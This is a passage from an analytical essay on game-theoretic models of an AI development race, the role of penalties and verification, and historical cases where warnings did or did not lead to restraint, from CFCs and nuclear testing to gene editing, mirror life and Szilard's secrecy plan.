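Cooperation broke down between ranges of ten and 20 chips, as the theory predicted. The figures for the exact threshold and the widest range are the same as in 2012, which suggests that the paper reuses those groups. If so, the new evidence comes from only 30 groups, but the difference between the two narrowest ranges is probably too large to be due to chance. The players also kept fewer of their pledges as the range widened. They were all students at the same university, playing anonymously under the same rules, so their honesty seems to have depended on whether keeping a promise was in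 their interest.

People may learn more about a danger as they approach it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether this would help groups that started out uncertain. They had 240 people in Australia play for ten rounds in groups of six. Each player had $40 and would lose 90% of whatever remained unless the group paid a threshold amount into a common account. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss, compared with 42% for groups that knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Some groups that started out uncertain learned halfway through that it lay between $84 and $156, but they did no better, with a 38% chance. Others learned that it lay between $108 and $132, and they had a 61% chance.

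With only ten groups in each condition, the difference between 61% and 42% could be due to chance. Even after the precise warning, only two groups in ten paid the $132 that would have made them safe, although that was just $22 a player. Most aimed for about $120, which left them with an even chance of disaster.

The same researchers then tested a warning with worse news. In Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (2026), 750 people played online in groups of five, with 40 tokens each. When groups knew they needed 100 tokens, half their total, every group succeeded. When they knew they needed 150, only 64% did. Of the groups that knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200, 28% reached 150. Other groups began with a range of 50 to 150 and learned halfway through that the threshold was now between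 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155. They then contributed much more, but only 28% and 36% of them, respectively, reached 150. A group that had contributed 60 tokens by then needed 90 of the 100 it was still allowed to contribute to reach 150.

Knowing exactly where the danger lies is therefore not enough to make people hold back if they would have to give up most of what they have. If a technology becomes more valuable as it becomes more dangerous, people may have the most to lose from holding back by the time the warning is precise.

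In an earlier experiment cited by Hurlstone and colleagues, groups cooperated more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when they faced none. In the 2012 experiment, too, groups that did not know the threshold bought nearly 80 chips, although purely selfish players would have bought none. Most of those chips did nothing to prevent the catastrophe, because the group needed at least 100. But where harm grows gradually, even partial restraint prevents some of it.

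### Why a technology race is harder

In some ways these games are easier than a technology race. A player who let the others pay saved only the price of some chips, whereas a company that races may hope to own a market, and a government to dominate its rivals. The players also saw the same odds, and generous players could make up for a stingy one. If one reckless developer can cause the disaster, the others can't make up for it by holding back. If ten developers could each build the technology, and each has an independent 95% chance of fearing it enough to stop, the chance that all ten stop is only about 60%.

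A larger prize raises the level of danger at which holding back makes sense. If racing alone were worth 8 instead of 4 in the two-company example, *p* would have to exceed 0.5 instead of 0.1. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, gives a general version for two countries. The first to develop AI that can do most human mental work gets *A*, and the other gets *B*. If either country accelerates, both bear an expected loss *c*. A country that stays cautious while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, below one half, of still being first. Before subtracting *c*, a country that accelerates against a cautious rival gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than *c*, and in a coordination game if it is smaller. If the winner gets 20,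 the loser gets 10 and a cautious country has a 20% chance of beating an accelerating rival, they are in a coordination game only if each country's expected loss is more than 3.

Countries that interact repeatedly can also punish each other for racing by accelerating their own development later. Abraham and colleagues find that this threat works better when cautious development brings large benefits along the way and the decisive breakthrough is unlikely to come soon. In their formula, raising the chance of a breakthrough in each round from 10% to 50% gives the net gain from racing nine times as much weight relative to the benefits of continued caution. Governments that wait until a breakthrough looks close will therefore find it harder to deter each other from racing.

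*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) finds, more hopefully, that a state may have reason to pause even if its rival races. The paper assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of an uncontrolled superintelligence, and it measures the loss from that outcome against the value of winning safely. In a winner-takes-all race between two evenly matched states, where small advantages matter a great deal, the paper's formulas imply that both will race if the loss is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning. Above that, they can hold back together if they trust each other. Above about 8.9 times, each would pause whatever the other did.

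In the two-company example, one racer is enough to create all the danger, so a company that stops alone gives up its share of the prize and makes nobody safer. Roussel and colleagues instead assume that only the winner's precautions matter, and that a state that pauses may still win with a safe system. Under those assumptions, pausing alone lowers the risk. But a state that has stopped developing the technology cannot win, so their "pause" looks more like slow, careful development than a moratorium.

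In their model, two states can also agree on the danger and still choose differently. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win nine times out of ten if both follow the same policy, and disaster is twice as bad as winning is good. With the other assumptions unchanged, the leader does best to pause, while the laggard does best to race because recklessness is its only real chance of catching up.

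In both models, the two sides see the same risks, and both papers leave differing beliefs to future work. Yet the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's project continued to disagree widely about the risk. Someone who put *p* at the sceptics' 0.12% would race in the two-company example unless the loss from the disaster were more than 830 times the gain from racing alone.

### Whether a large prize implies a large danger

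Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, try to get round this disagreement by arguing that anyone who thinks the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, which is the usual case for racing, should also think the race is dangerous. Rivals that expected such an advantage would have reason to attack before the work was finished. The system would also have to improve so fast to provide it that its builders could easily lose control. If they kept control, a handful of people would hold more power than any democracy could check. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a trust dilemma, another name for this kind of coordination game, and would race only if they expected others to.

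They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both states cooperate and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks the chance that its rival will cooperate is greater than about 11%. This supports their claim that verification could be "far from perfect" and still work.

But with these numbers, a state loses little by being the only one to stop. A state that held back while its rival built a decisive weapon would be at the rival's mercy, which Katzke and Futerman treat as a worst case elsewhere in their paper. If that outcome were worth −50 instead of 0, the state would have to be about 86% sure that its rival would hold back too. They could answer that a race might end just as badly, in which case the state could hold back with less trust. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* correctly points out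 that the fear of losing never makes mutual restraint unstable, but the fear does raise the amount of trust that restraint requires.

In another of their examples, a government knows the danger and races anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States stops, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead. If inspections brought the 20% down to 5%, the same government would stop, without being any more afraid of the technology.

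The argument also applies only to those who expect a decisive weapon. A company that expects large profits and little danger can accept every step of the reasoning and still develop the technology, because it doesn't share the starting assumption.

### When knowing more about a rival makes things worse

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early model of an AI race that Roussel and colleagues build on. Each team chooses how careful to be, and care slows it down. Surprisingly, knowing more about one another's progress can increase the risk of disaster. Two teams that know they are level can each win by being slightly less careful than the other, so each keeps cutting its precautions. A team that can't see its rivals' progress doesn't know whether a cut would change who wins, but knows that it would make its own system more dangerous.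 In the model, more teams and greater hostility between them also raise the risk.

This does not contradict the case for common knowledge, because the information is of a different kind. Rivals have more reason to hold back when they learn that they all fear the technology or are all keeping an agreement, but more reason to hurry when they learn that the race is close. Harris calls for clarity without distinguishing these two kinds of information, which are hard to separate in practice. For example, a company that publishes a frightening test result to warn others also tells them how far it has got.

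### What penalties and verification add

Penalties change the payoffs without changing anyone's beliefs. In the two-company example, a government fine of more than 1 for racing makes holding back the better choice, whatever the rival does and however small the danger seems. For a company that puts *p* at 0.05, a fine above 0.5 is enough if it trusts its rival to hold back too. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game with the widest range, a player who buys an expensive chip gets back €0.20. A fine of more than €0.80 for each chip withheld would therefore make her buy it if the others were doing their part, and nobody would pay the fine if everyone contributed.

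Unlike companies, states have no government above them, so they have to punish one another. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend trade restrictions against countries that stay outside a treaty, like those in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. A country that would lose more from the restrictions than it gains by staying out will want to join, as long as it is sure that others will join too, because a treaty with only three members can do little damage to a country that trades with everyone else. Trade restrictions turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, but governments still need enough trust to get the first members to join. Barrett and Dannenberg add that technical standards can work in the same way if each country gains more from a standard as others adopt it, as with the rules that limit releases of oil from tankers.

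The penalty also has to be believable. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed that countries be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman think that the prospect of conflict may be enough enforcement once leaders understand the danger. But an attack on a nuclear power could kill millions of people in the attacking country, so a government tempted to cheat may reasonably doubt that anyone would carry it out. Refusing to trade harms the punishing country much less, so the threat is easier to believe, but it also hurts the cheat less.

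Verification supplies the trust that a coordination game requires. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that knows its rival has stopped still does better by racing. If it puts *p* at 0.05, it expects to collect 3.5 by racing alone. Verification can help such a company hold back if its rival can catch it cheating early enough to respond. Suppose a company that races has a chance *d* of being caught in time for its rival to race too. Its expected payoff falls from 4 − 10*p* to 4 − 3*d* − 10*p*, so a company that puts *p* at 0.05 will hold back if *d* is more than one in six. The rival must therefore still be able to restart quickly. Even perfect inspection will fail if a lead of a few weeks decides the race.

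Inspections are also risky for those who allow them. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because transparency conflicts with security. An inspector who sees enough to detect cheating may also see enough to help plan an attack. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that agreements are hardest to reach when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is used throughout the economy. Both are true of AI in general. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easier to identify because it would need the largest data centres, though they concede that better algorithms or training spread over many sites could change this. If Armstrong and his co-authors are right, inspectors should also reveal as little as possible about who is ahead. For example, they could confirm that a data centre has not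 run a forbidden training job without reporting how good its owner's systems are.

A leading state could instead try to make losing less frightening by promising not to use its advantage against the others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why rivals would find this promise hard to believe. A state that has gained overwhelming power may no longer care about the consequences that once made it keep its promises, such as a damaged reputation. The people in charge may also change, or come to want different things once domination is possible. Patell and Guest think partial reassurance may still prevent a war if rivals are unsure that such an advantage is possible or that the leading state would abuse it.

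Penalties on developers have the same weakness. A developer that expects the overwhelming lead Barnett and colleagues describe has little to fear from a later fine or trade ban. A penalty can deter such a developer only if it takes effect while the developer still needs other people's chips, money and customers.

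## Cases where a warning came before restraint

In laboratory games and models, researchers set how dangerous a race is and how much the winner gets. They can't set these in historical cases, but they can see what governments, companies and scientists did when real money and weapons were at stake. In each of the five cases below, somebody warned of a harm and somebody held back. Harris cites three of them: ozone, nuclear tests and gene editing. To judge whether foresight produced the restraint, we need to know whether the harm was still only a prediction, how much people wanted the technology, who gave it up and for how long, and what else could have led them to hold back.

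| Technology | Main warning | First clear damage or breach | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals that destroy ozone | 1974 | 1985, ozone hole reported | 1978, American ban on most spray cans that used them; 1987, Montreal Protocol |
| Nuclear tests in the open air | 1957–58, scientists' petition | 1954, fallout injuries | 1958–61, informal moratorium; 1963, treaty |
| Recombinant DNA | 1974 | None known | 1974–75, voluntary moratorium; 1976, American guidelines |
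| Heritable gene editing | 2015 | 2018, birth of edited twins | 2015, American budget rule; 2021, Chinese criminal law |
| Mirror life | 2024 | None | 2026, American ban on federal funding |

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that do not burn, and by the early 1970s manufacturers used them in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that this stability made them dangerous. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so one atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

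Before anyone had measured any ozone loss, Molina and Rowland predicted from chemistry that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. They estimated that the layer would eventually shrink by about 7 to 13 per cent if companies kept producing CFCs at the same rate. Chemical manufacturers disputed the theory, but American shoppers began to avoid spray cans, and in 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its products. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in nearly all sprays, which had made up about half of the country's CFC use. Canada, Norway and Sweden adopted similar bans.

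The American aerosol ban is good evidence for Harris's view, because people acted on a prediction seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. The ban was also easy, since other propellants, such as butane, cost less than CFCs, and a deodorant stick needs no propellant. Americans kept using CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and foams, where they were harder to replace. The European Community, whose members had large CFC producers to protect, asked for only a 30 per cent cut in their use in aerosols. World CFC production dipped, then rose again in the 1980s as other uses grew.

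Meanwhile the forecast became less alarming. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss of ozone at about 16 per cent in 1979, 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its search for substitutes by the early 1980s. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation on ozone but did not limit CFCs. After 11 years, foresight alone had led a few countries to ban the most dispensable use of CFCs and governments to agree on a framework for further talks.

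Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station had fallen by about 40 per cent since the mid-1970s. No model had predicted this, because none included the reactions on ice particles in polar clouds. Molina and Rowland had identified the right chemical but had not predicted where the loss would occur or how fast.

The Montreal Protocol was signed in September 1987, after the ozone hole had been discovered, but Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, denied that the hole brought it about. He wrote that the negotiators did not discuss the hole because scientists could not yet explain it, and that the treaty rested on theory. The measurements that tied the hole to chlorine came out two weeks after the signing. Benedick is right about the formal talks, but officials and voters had seen satellite pictures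 of the hole, which could have frightened them just as much without an explanation. DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs in September 1986, partly for commercial reasons. An environmental group had sued to make the American government regulate CFCs further, and DuPont preferred rules that would also bind its foreign competitors.

The treaty required rich countries to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries got ten more years. Members could not import CFCs from countries that stayed outside, so a country that refused to join would lose its export market. The United States needed little of this pressure. Its Environmental Protection Agency put the country's costs at about $21 billion and its benefits, mostly from avoided deaths from skin cancer, at about $3.6 trillion. Even if no other country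 had joined, the agency expected benefits of about $1.4 trillion. On those figures the United States gained by cutting CFCs whatever other countries did, so it faced neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a coordination game.

Visible harm played a larger part in the next step, the complete phase-out of CFCs. In March 1988 an international panel confirmed that CFCs were the main cause of the ozone hole and found that ozone had also thinned over the populated northern latitudes. Within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to phase them out completely by 2000 and set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs, after which China and India joined. Scientists had already identified CFCs as a threat, and their warning had led to negotiations, so governments had a treaty they could tighten when the damage appeared. Without the damage, they might have gone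 no further than cutting CFCs by half.

Harris exaggerated in saying that countries agreed the protocol "just before we would have lost our ability to act forever". Scientists have not identified a deadline in the late 1980s after which a treaty would have been useless. However, CFCs last for 50 to 100 years in the air, so every year of delay would have added to the damage for decades.

### Nuclear tests

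The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests is a weaker example of foresight, because the tests had already hurt people. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, with two and a half times the expected force. Fallout burned the inhabitants of Rongelap, an atoll downwind, and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, whose radio operator died that September. Within weeks of the explosion, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing.

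The case against nuclear testing also relied on predicted harm. Tests scattered strontium-90, a radioactive substance that behaves like calcium and passes from grass to milk to children's bones. From 1958, scientists and volunteers in St. Louis collected hundreds of thousands of baby teeth and found that the amount of strontium-90 in them was rising steeply. They could measure the strontium but only predict the cancers, because no doctor could tell which cases of leukaemia the tests had caused. The chemist Linus Pauling collected more than 9,000 scientists' signatures for a petition against testing on these grounds. President John F. Kennedy used the same argument when he presented the treaty to Americans in July 1963, warning of children "with cancer in their bones".

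The first attempt at restraint was a halt in nuclear testing, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began in November 1958 without a treaty. It lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The United States followed two weeks later, and in 1962 countries carried out more tests than in any other year. The Cuban missile crisis that October came close to nuclear war and made Kennedy and Khrushchev more willing to bargain.

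The treaty that the Americans and Soviets signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. Both sides had known about the danger of an arms race and said they wanted a complete ban. They could not agree on one because the Americans wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, to tell small underground explosions from earthquakes, and the Soviets offered at most three. Tests in the open air needed no inspectors because other countries could detect them from far away.

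Underground testing was also a good substitute. American military chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the government kept up a vigorous underground programme, and both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before. France, which did not sign, tested in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, the harm people had seen and measured, but it did little to slow the development of weapons.

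Harris adds that people built an infrastructure for mutual monitoring and enforcement. He seems to mean the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, whose organisation runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, since the 1963 treaty created no inspectorate. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Joint Civil Society Statement to the 13th Article XIV Conference* (2023), 186 countries had signed the 1996 treaty and testing had become taboo. The taboo is strong but incomplete, because India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested since 1996. The treaty has never entered into force, because the United States and China, among others, have not ratified it. By 1996 the main nuclear powers had the results of about 2,000 tests and could use computers to check designs, so giving up further explosions was a much smaller sacrifice than it would have been in 1963.

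### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. After another biologist, Robert Pollack, heard of the plan in 1971 and asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people, Berg postponed the experiment.

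By 1974 many more laboratories could do such work. In July of that year Berg and ten other leading scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment until they knew more: giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and inserting genes from animal viruses. No one had fallen ill, and the scientists described the danger as potential. They were also the people who stood to gain most from the research. As far as anyone knows, scientists around the world complied.

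About 150 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what to do next. They replaced the general halt with graded precautions. The riskier an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and many experiments had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside it. They postponed a few experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American biomedical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976.

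The moratorium before Asilomar is the best early case of scientists holding back over a harm they had only imagined, but it also shows how little they had to give up. It covered a small part of the field, lasted about seven months, and came with a promise of a meeting that would let work resume. Scientists who waited lost little ground because their rivals were waiting too, and the few laboratories able to do the work knew one another. Scientists also had a selfish reason to set their own rules, since politicians might otherwise set stricter ones. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did stop some of Harvard's experiments for several months. Asilomar did not settle what to do about people who meant harm. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda, while the Soviet Union was building a secret programme that would use the new methods.

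Most biologists later concluded that they had overestimated the danger. In experiments published in 1979, NIH researchers gave mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse virus, and the mice rarely or never became infected. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in stages from 1978, and by 1982 diabetics could buy human insulin made by modified bacteria. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret it. Berg kept defending it, partly because the scientists' openness had earned them public trust.

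It is usually hard to tell whether a heeded warning was needed. In this case, researchers later did the experiments they had put off, under looser rules and in thousands of laboratories, without causing the feared epidemics. The scientists' foresight did lead them to hold back, but the danger was probably much smaller than they thought. Their mistake delayed research in one field by a year or two. A ban lasting decades would have denied diabetics the insulin they now use.

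### Heritable gene editing

Changes to the DNA of a human egg, sperm or embryo can pass to all later generations. Many governments decided against making such changes long before anyone could make them well, and a 1997 European convention prohibited them. The question became urgent after 2012, when biologists developed CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting DNA. In March 2015 two groups of scientists warned in *Nature* and *Science* against using it to create babies with edited DNA. A month later a team in Guangzhou reported the first edits to human embryos, which could not have developed into children. Few of the edits worked, and many cuts landed in the wrong place.

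The warnings gave two reasons for restraint. One was that an edit in the wrong place could make a child ill, an objection that lasts only until the tools improve. UN News (2015) reported a more lasting objection from the International Bioethics Committee of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, which warned that heritable changes would endanger the equal dignity of human beings and "renew eugenics". Even so, Schaeffer's *UNESCO Calls for Moratorium on Edits to the Human Genome* described the committee's report as a call for a temporary moratorium. People who support a moratorium for different reasons may later disagree about when to end it.

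He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, knew about the warnings and went ahead. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Their father carried the virus, but doctors could already safely prevent him from passing it to the children by washing the sperm. A third edited child was born the following year. Scientists in China and elsewhere condemned him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

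Harris said that once the risk of unintended edits became clear, "even the US and China coordinated to prevent that kind of research". There is little to support this. The American and Chinese academies of science did host a summit in Washington in December 2015, together with Britain's Royal Society. Its organisers said it would be irresponsible to create edited babies until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. But they were scientists, and the two governments made no agreement. Each adopted its own rules at a different time, and neither set of rules prevents the research in general:

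- In the United States, Congress added a clause to the budget in December 2015 that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. It has kept renewing the clause. Scientists may still edit embryos in the laboratory with private money, unless state law forbids it.
- China's health ministry had told fertility clinics in 2003 not to alter the genes of embryos, but the rule carried weak penalties. After He's trial the legislature made implanting an edited embryo a crime, with up to seven years in prison, from March 2021. Chinese scientists may also study edited embryos for up to 14 days.

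The American rule came before any gene-edited child existed, so it fits Harris's claim about foresight but not his claim about coordination. China passed its tougher law after the scandal over He Jiankui's experiment. That experiment also shows how easily one person can break a shared rule. Almost every expert agreed in 2018 that nobody should create edited children yet, but a single team did so with ordinary equipment.

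The restraint on embryo editing has held while the technology has offered most parents little they could not get in another way. A couple who risk passing on a genetic disease can usually have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Parents who wanted a cleverer child would be relying on genes that are poorly understood, and a government that wanted cleverer citizens would have to wait 20 years to see the result. Barnett and colleagues argue that people had little reason to want cloning either.

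Investors have since begun to test this restraint. In 2025 at least three American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive, said they wanted to develop embryo editing. Preventive raised about $30 million, with backing from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It said it would first study whether editing could be made safe, and would not proceed if it could not. In May that year three organisations of gene-therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium. As editing becomes more accurate, the safety objection, on which the 2015 summit could most easily agree, will weaken. The companies can also move to a country without a ban.

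### Mirror life

Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use only one. Their amino acids are almost all left-handed and their sugars right-handed. Chemists can already make some proteins and strands of DNA in the opposite form. The body breaks these down slowly, so they may lead to longer-lasting drugs. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of reversed molecules and would be able to reproduce. Evolution cannot produce one because it works in small steps and would have to reverse every molecule at once.

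The World Health Organization (WHO) describes the danger in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, and so do the viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check. A mirror bacterium might evade them all, infect people, animals and plants, and spread through soil and water like an invasive species. Only a few existing antibiotics would work on it. Scientists might develop a vaccine for people, but they could not protect every other species at risk.

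Tom Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that scientists had warned against mirror organisms as early as 1992, but nobody examined the risk thoroughly for three decades. The European Union, the United States and China all funded projects on mirror life, some as late as 2019. Thirty-eight scientists from nine countries published a warning in *Science* in December 2024, with a long technical report. They wrote that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence showed otherwise.

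Some of the 38 had themselves worked towards building a mirror cell before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an online essay published with the warning, explains that they had assumed mirror life would barely interact with ordinary life and so would be harmless. They changed their minds when they looked more closely, and many of them signed the warning. This case links foresight to restraint as directly as any other, because the same people pursued a goal, learned of a danger and gave up the goal, with no accident, lawsuit or new rule in between to explain the change.

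The scientists did not have to give up much. *Biological risk from the mirror world* describes a small field with little money. The main proposed use for mirror bacteria is to make mirror molecules, and WHO notes that improved chemical methods could supply those without a living organism. The J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics laboratory that helped to pioneer synthetic cells, says in *Risks of mirror bacteria* that it can think of "no beneficial application" that would offset the risks. A scientist who drops the project may lose a grant and the chance of a famous result, but can still study mirror molecules.

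This also makes it less important whether the warning is right. Nobody can test it fully without making the organism, and biologists have overestimated a danger before, with recombinant DNA. But if the warning about mirror life is wrong, the world would lose very little by heeding it. Jonas's rule of giving priority to the bad prognosis works well here because avoiding mirror life is itself expected to do hardly any harm.

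Funders and official bodies have responded quickly by their usual standards, though mostly with words:

- Several American funders told The Biologist or announced elsewhere that they would not pay for attempts to create mirror life. The main British research funder, UKRI, went only as far as adding it to its guidance on misuse.
- The Sloan Foundation's *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund* grant paid for scientists to discuss the threat. At a meeting in 2025 to mark 50 years since Asilomar, "no one argued" that the benefits of creating mirror life outweighed the risks, according to a report in *Science* quoted in slides for the US National Academies.
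- The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* brief calls for a global forum to set red lines well before anyone can build such an organism.
- The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) report names advances in mirror biology as a longer-term risk, and GCBR Organization Updates (2026) notes that it promises work on reducing that risk, including through international talks.
- The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association issued a joint statement in 2026. In it NTI and its Chinese partner reaffirmed "the shared view that such organisms should never be created".

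The joint statement is closer to Harris's picture of American and Chinese coordination than anything on gene editing. But it came out of unofficial talks and binds neither government.

The US government took the strongest official measure so far on 20 July 2026, when its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal money for research that makes biological agents more dangerous. A footnote lists the "creation of mirror organisms" as an example. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for the life sciences for up to five years. Universities that take federal money must also look for such work among their privately funded projects and report it. However, the policy does not forbid scientists to design dangerous organisms on a computer, and according to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States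 would take further legislation.

Foresight about mirror life led the White House to include the footnote, but it wrote the policy mainly to stop experiments that make viruses and bacteria more harmful. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site, explains that the Covid-19 pandemic had increased fear of such experiments because some people suspect that the virus came from a laboratory. The pandemic thus helped lead to rules that could also address mirror life, a danger that is still hypothetical. The article adds that no government had yet banned mirror life by law and that scientists disagreed about whether to do so now.

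Much of that disagreement concerns where to stop. To build a mirror bacterium, researchers would first need, among other things, a mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins in a cell. Some scientists consider building one the red line, WHO reports, while the slides for the National Academies argue against funding any "key enabling technologies". But a mirror ribosome would also be a good way to make mirror drugs, so banning it would sacrifice more benefits than banning the organism. Gérard Escher, an adviser to a Geneva foundation for science diplomacy, argued for clear and narrow red lines over sweeping frameworks, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). If the line is drawn too late, there may be no second chance. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) argues that there would be few reliable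 early signs, and that the first successful experiment might also be the moment when containment fails.

The restraint on mirror life is strong evidence of why scientists held back, but weak evidence that they will keep doing so. Nobody can yet make a mirror cell. Tom Ireland cites estimates that it would take another 10 to 30 years even if researchers were trying, and he knows of no group that is. Scientists have kept to their decision for two years, but breaking it would have gained them nothing in that time. Others are making larger mirror molecules and trying to assemble ordinary cells from scratch, both for good reasons. If they succeed, a mirror cell will become easier to build, and more people will be able to try.

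Kalra and colleagues suggest who might still make mirror life. Some people could reject the science, some could trust their own precautions, and a state could think it had found a weapon it could control. They want the United States to promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects that others are doing so. A government that believes the warning could easily keep this promise, because a second mirror bacterium would bring no advantage and no protection against the first. Unlike the companies in the two-company example, such a government has no reason to copy a rival, so it can hold back without trusting anyone else to do the same. The danger comes from people who do not believe the warning, since just one of them could cause the harm it describes.

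## Cases where a warning failed or sped the technology up

Physicists who saw clearly what the atomic bomb could do also saw what would happen if Hitler alone had one. Leo Szilard, who foresaw the bomb before anyone else, first tried to hold back the research and then helped start the American project. A government that fears mirror life has no such reason to race, because it gains nothing by making it before a rival does.

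### Szilard and the fear of a German bomb

Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a neutron could break up an atom and release two more neutrons, those could break up two more atoms, and so on until the material exploded. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with laboratories in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He expected colleagues to find this premature "until it will be too late to take any action", as Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Leading British physicists did think his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the methods he then had in mind.

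In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split uranium with neutrons. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi to keep any further work secret, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" By Szilard's later account, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Fermi thought it was cautious to play down an unlikely danger, but Szilard thought caution meant assuming the danger was real and taking precautions, much as Jonas later recommended.

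By mid-March 1939, Fermi and Szilard had both found that splitting uranium releases neutrons. German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia in the same week. Fermi still disliked secrecy, but he agreed to follow the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold back their papers. Szilard and his friends then drew up a plan that dealt with scientists' main selfish reason to publish, the wish to be first. Authors would still send papers to journals, to put the date of each discovery on record, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists agreed to support the plan, as did a rival group in Washington. Niels Bohr, the most respected physicist in Denmark, went along despite his doubts.

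The plan needed the French too, and Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. Joliot believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away, if possible at all. His team doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They had also read an American news release that wrongly credited a Washington laboratory with their discovery, so they thought the secret was already out. In April 1939 they published an estimate that each split atom released three or four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, which began to support research.

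Weart thinks the plan came "within an inch of success". That may be too generous, since German physicists could have done the same experiment, and Bohr and Fermi both doubted that the secrecy would last. But the French refused partly because Joliot's team expected others to publish even if it did not, and Weart suggests that a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have made the pact more believable.

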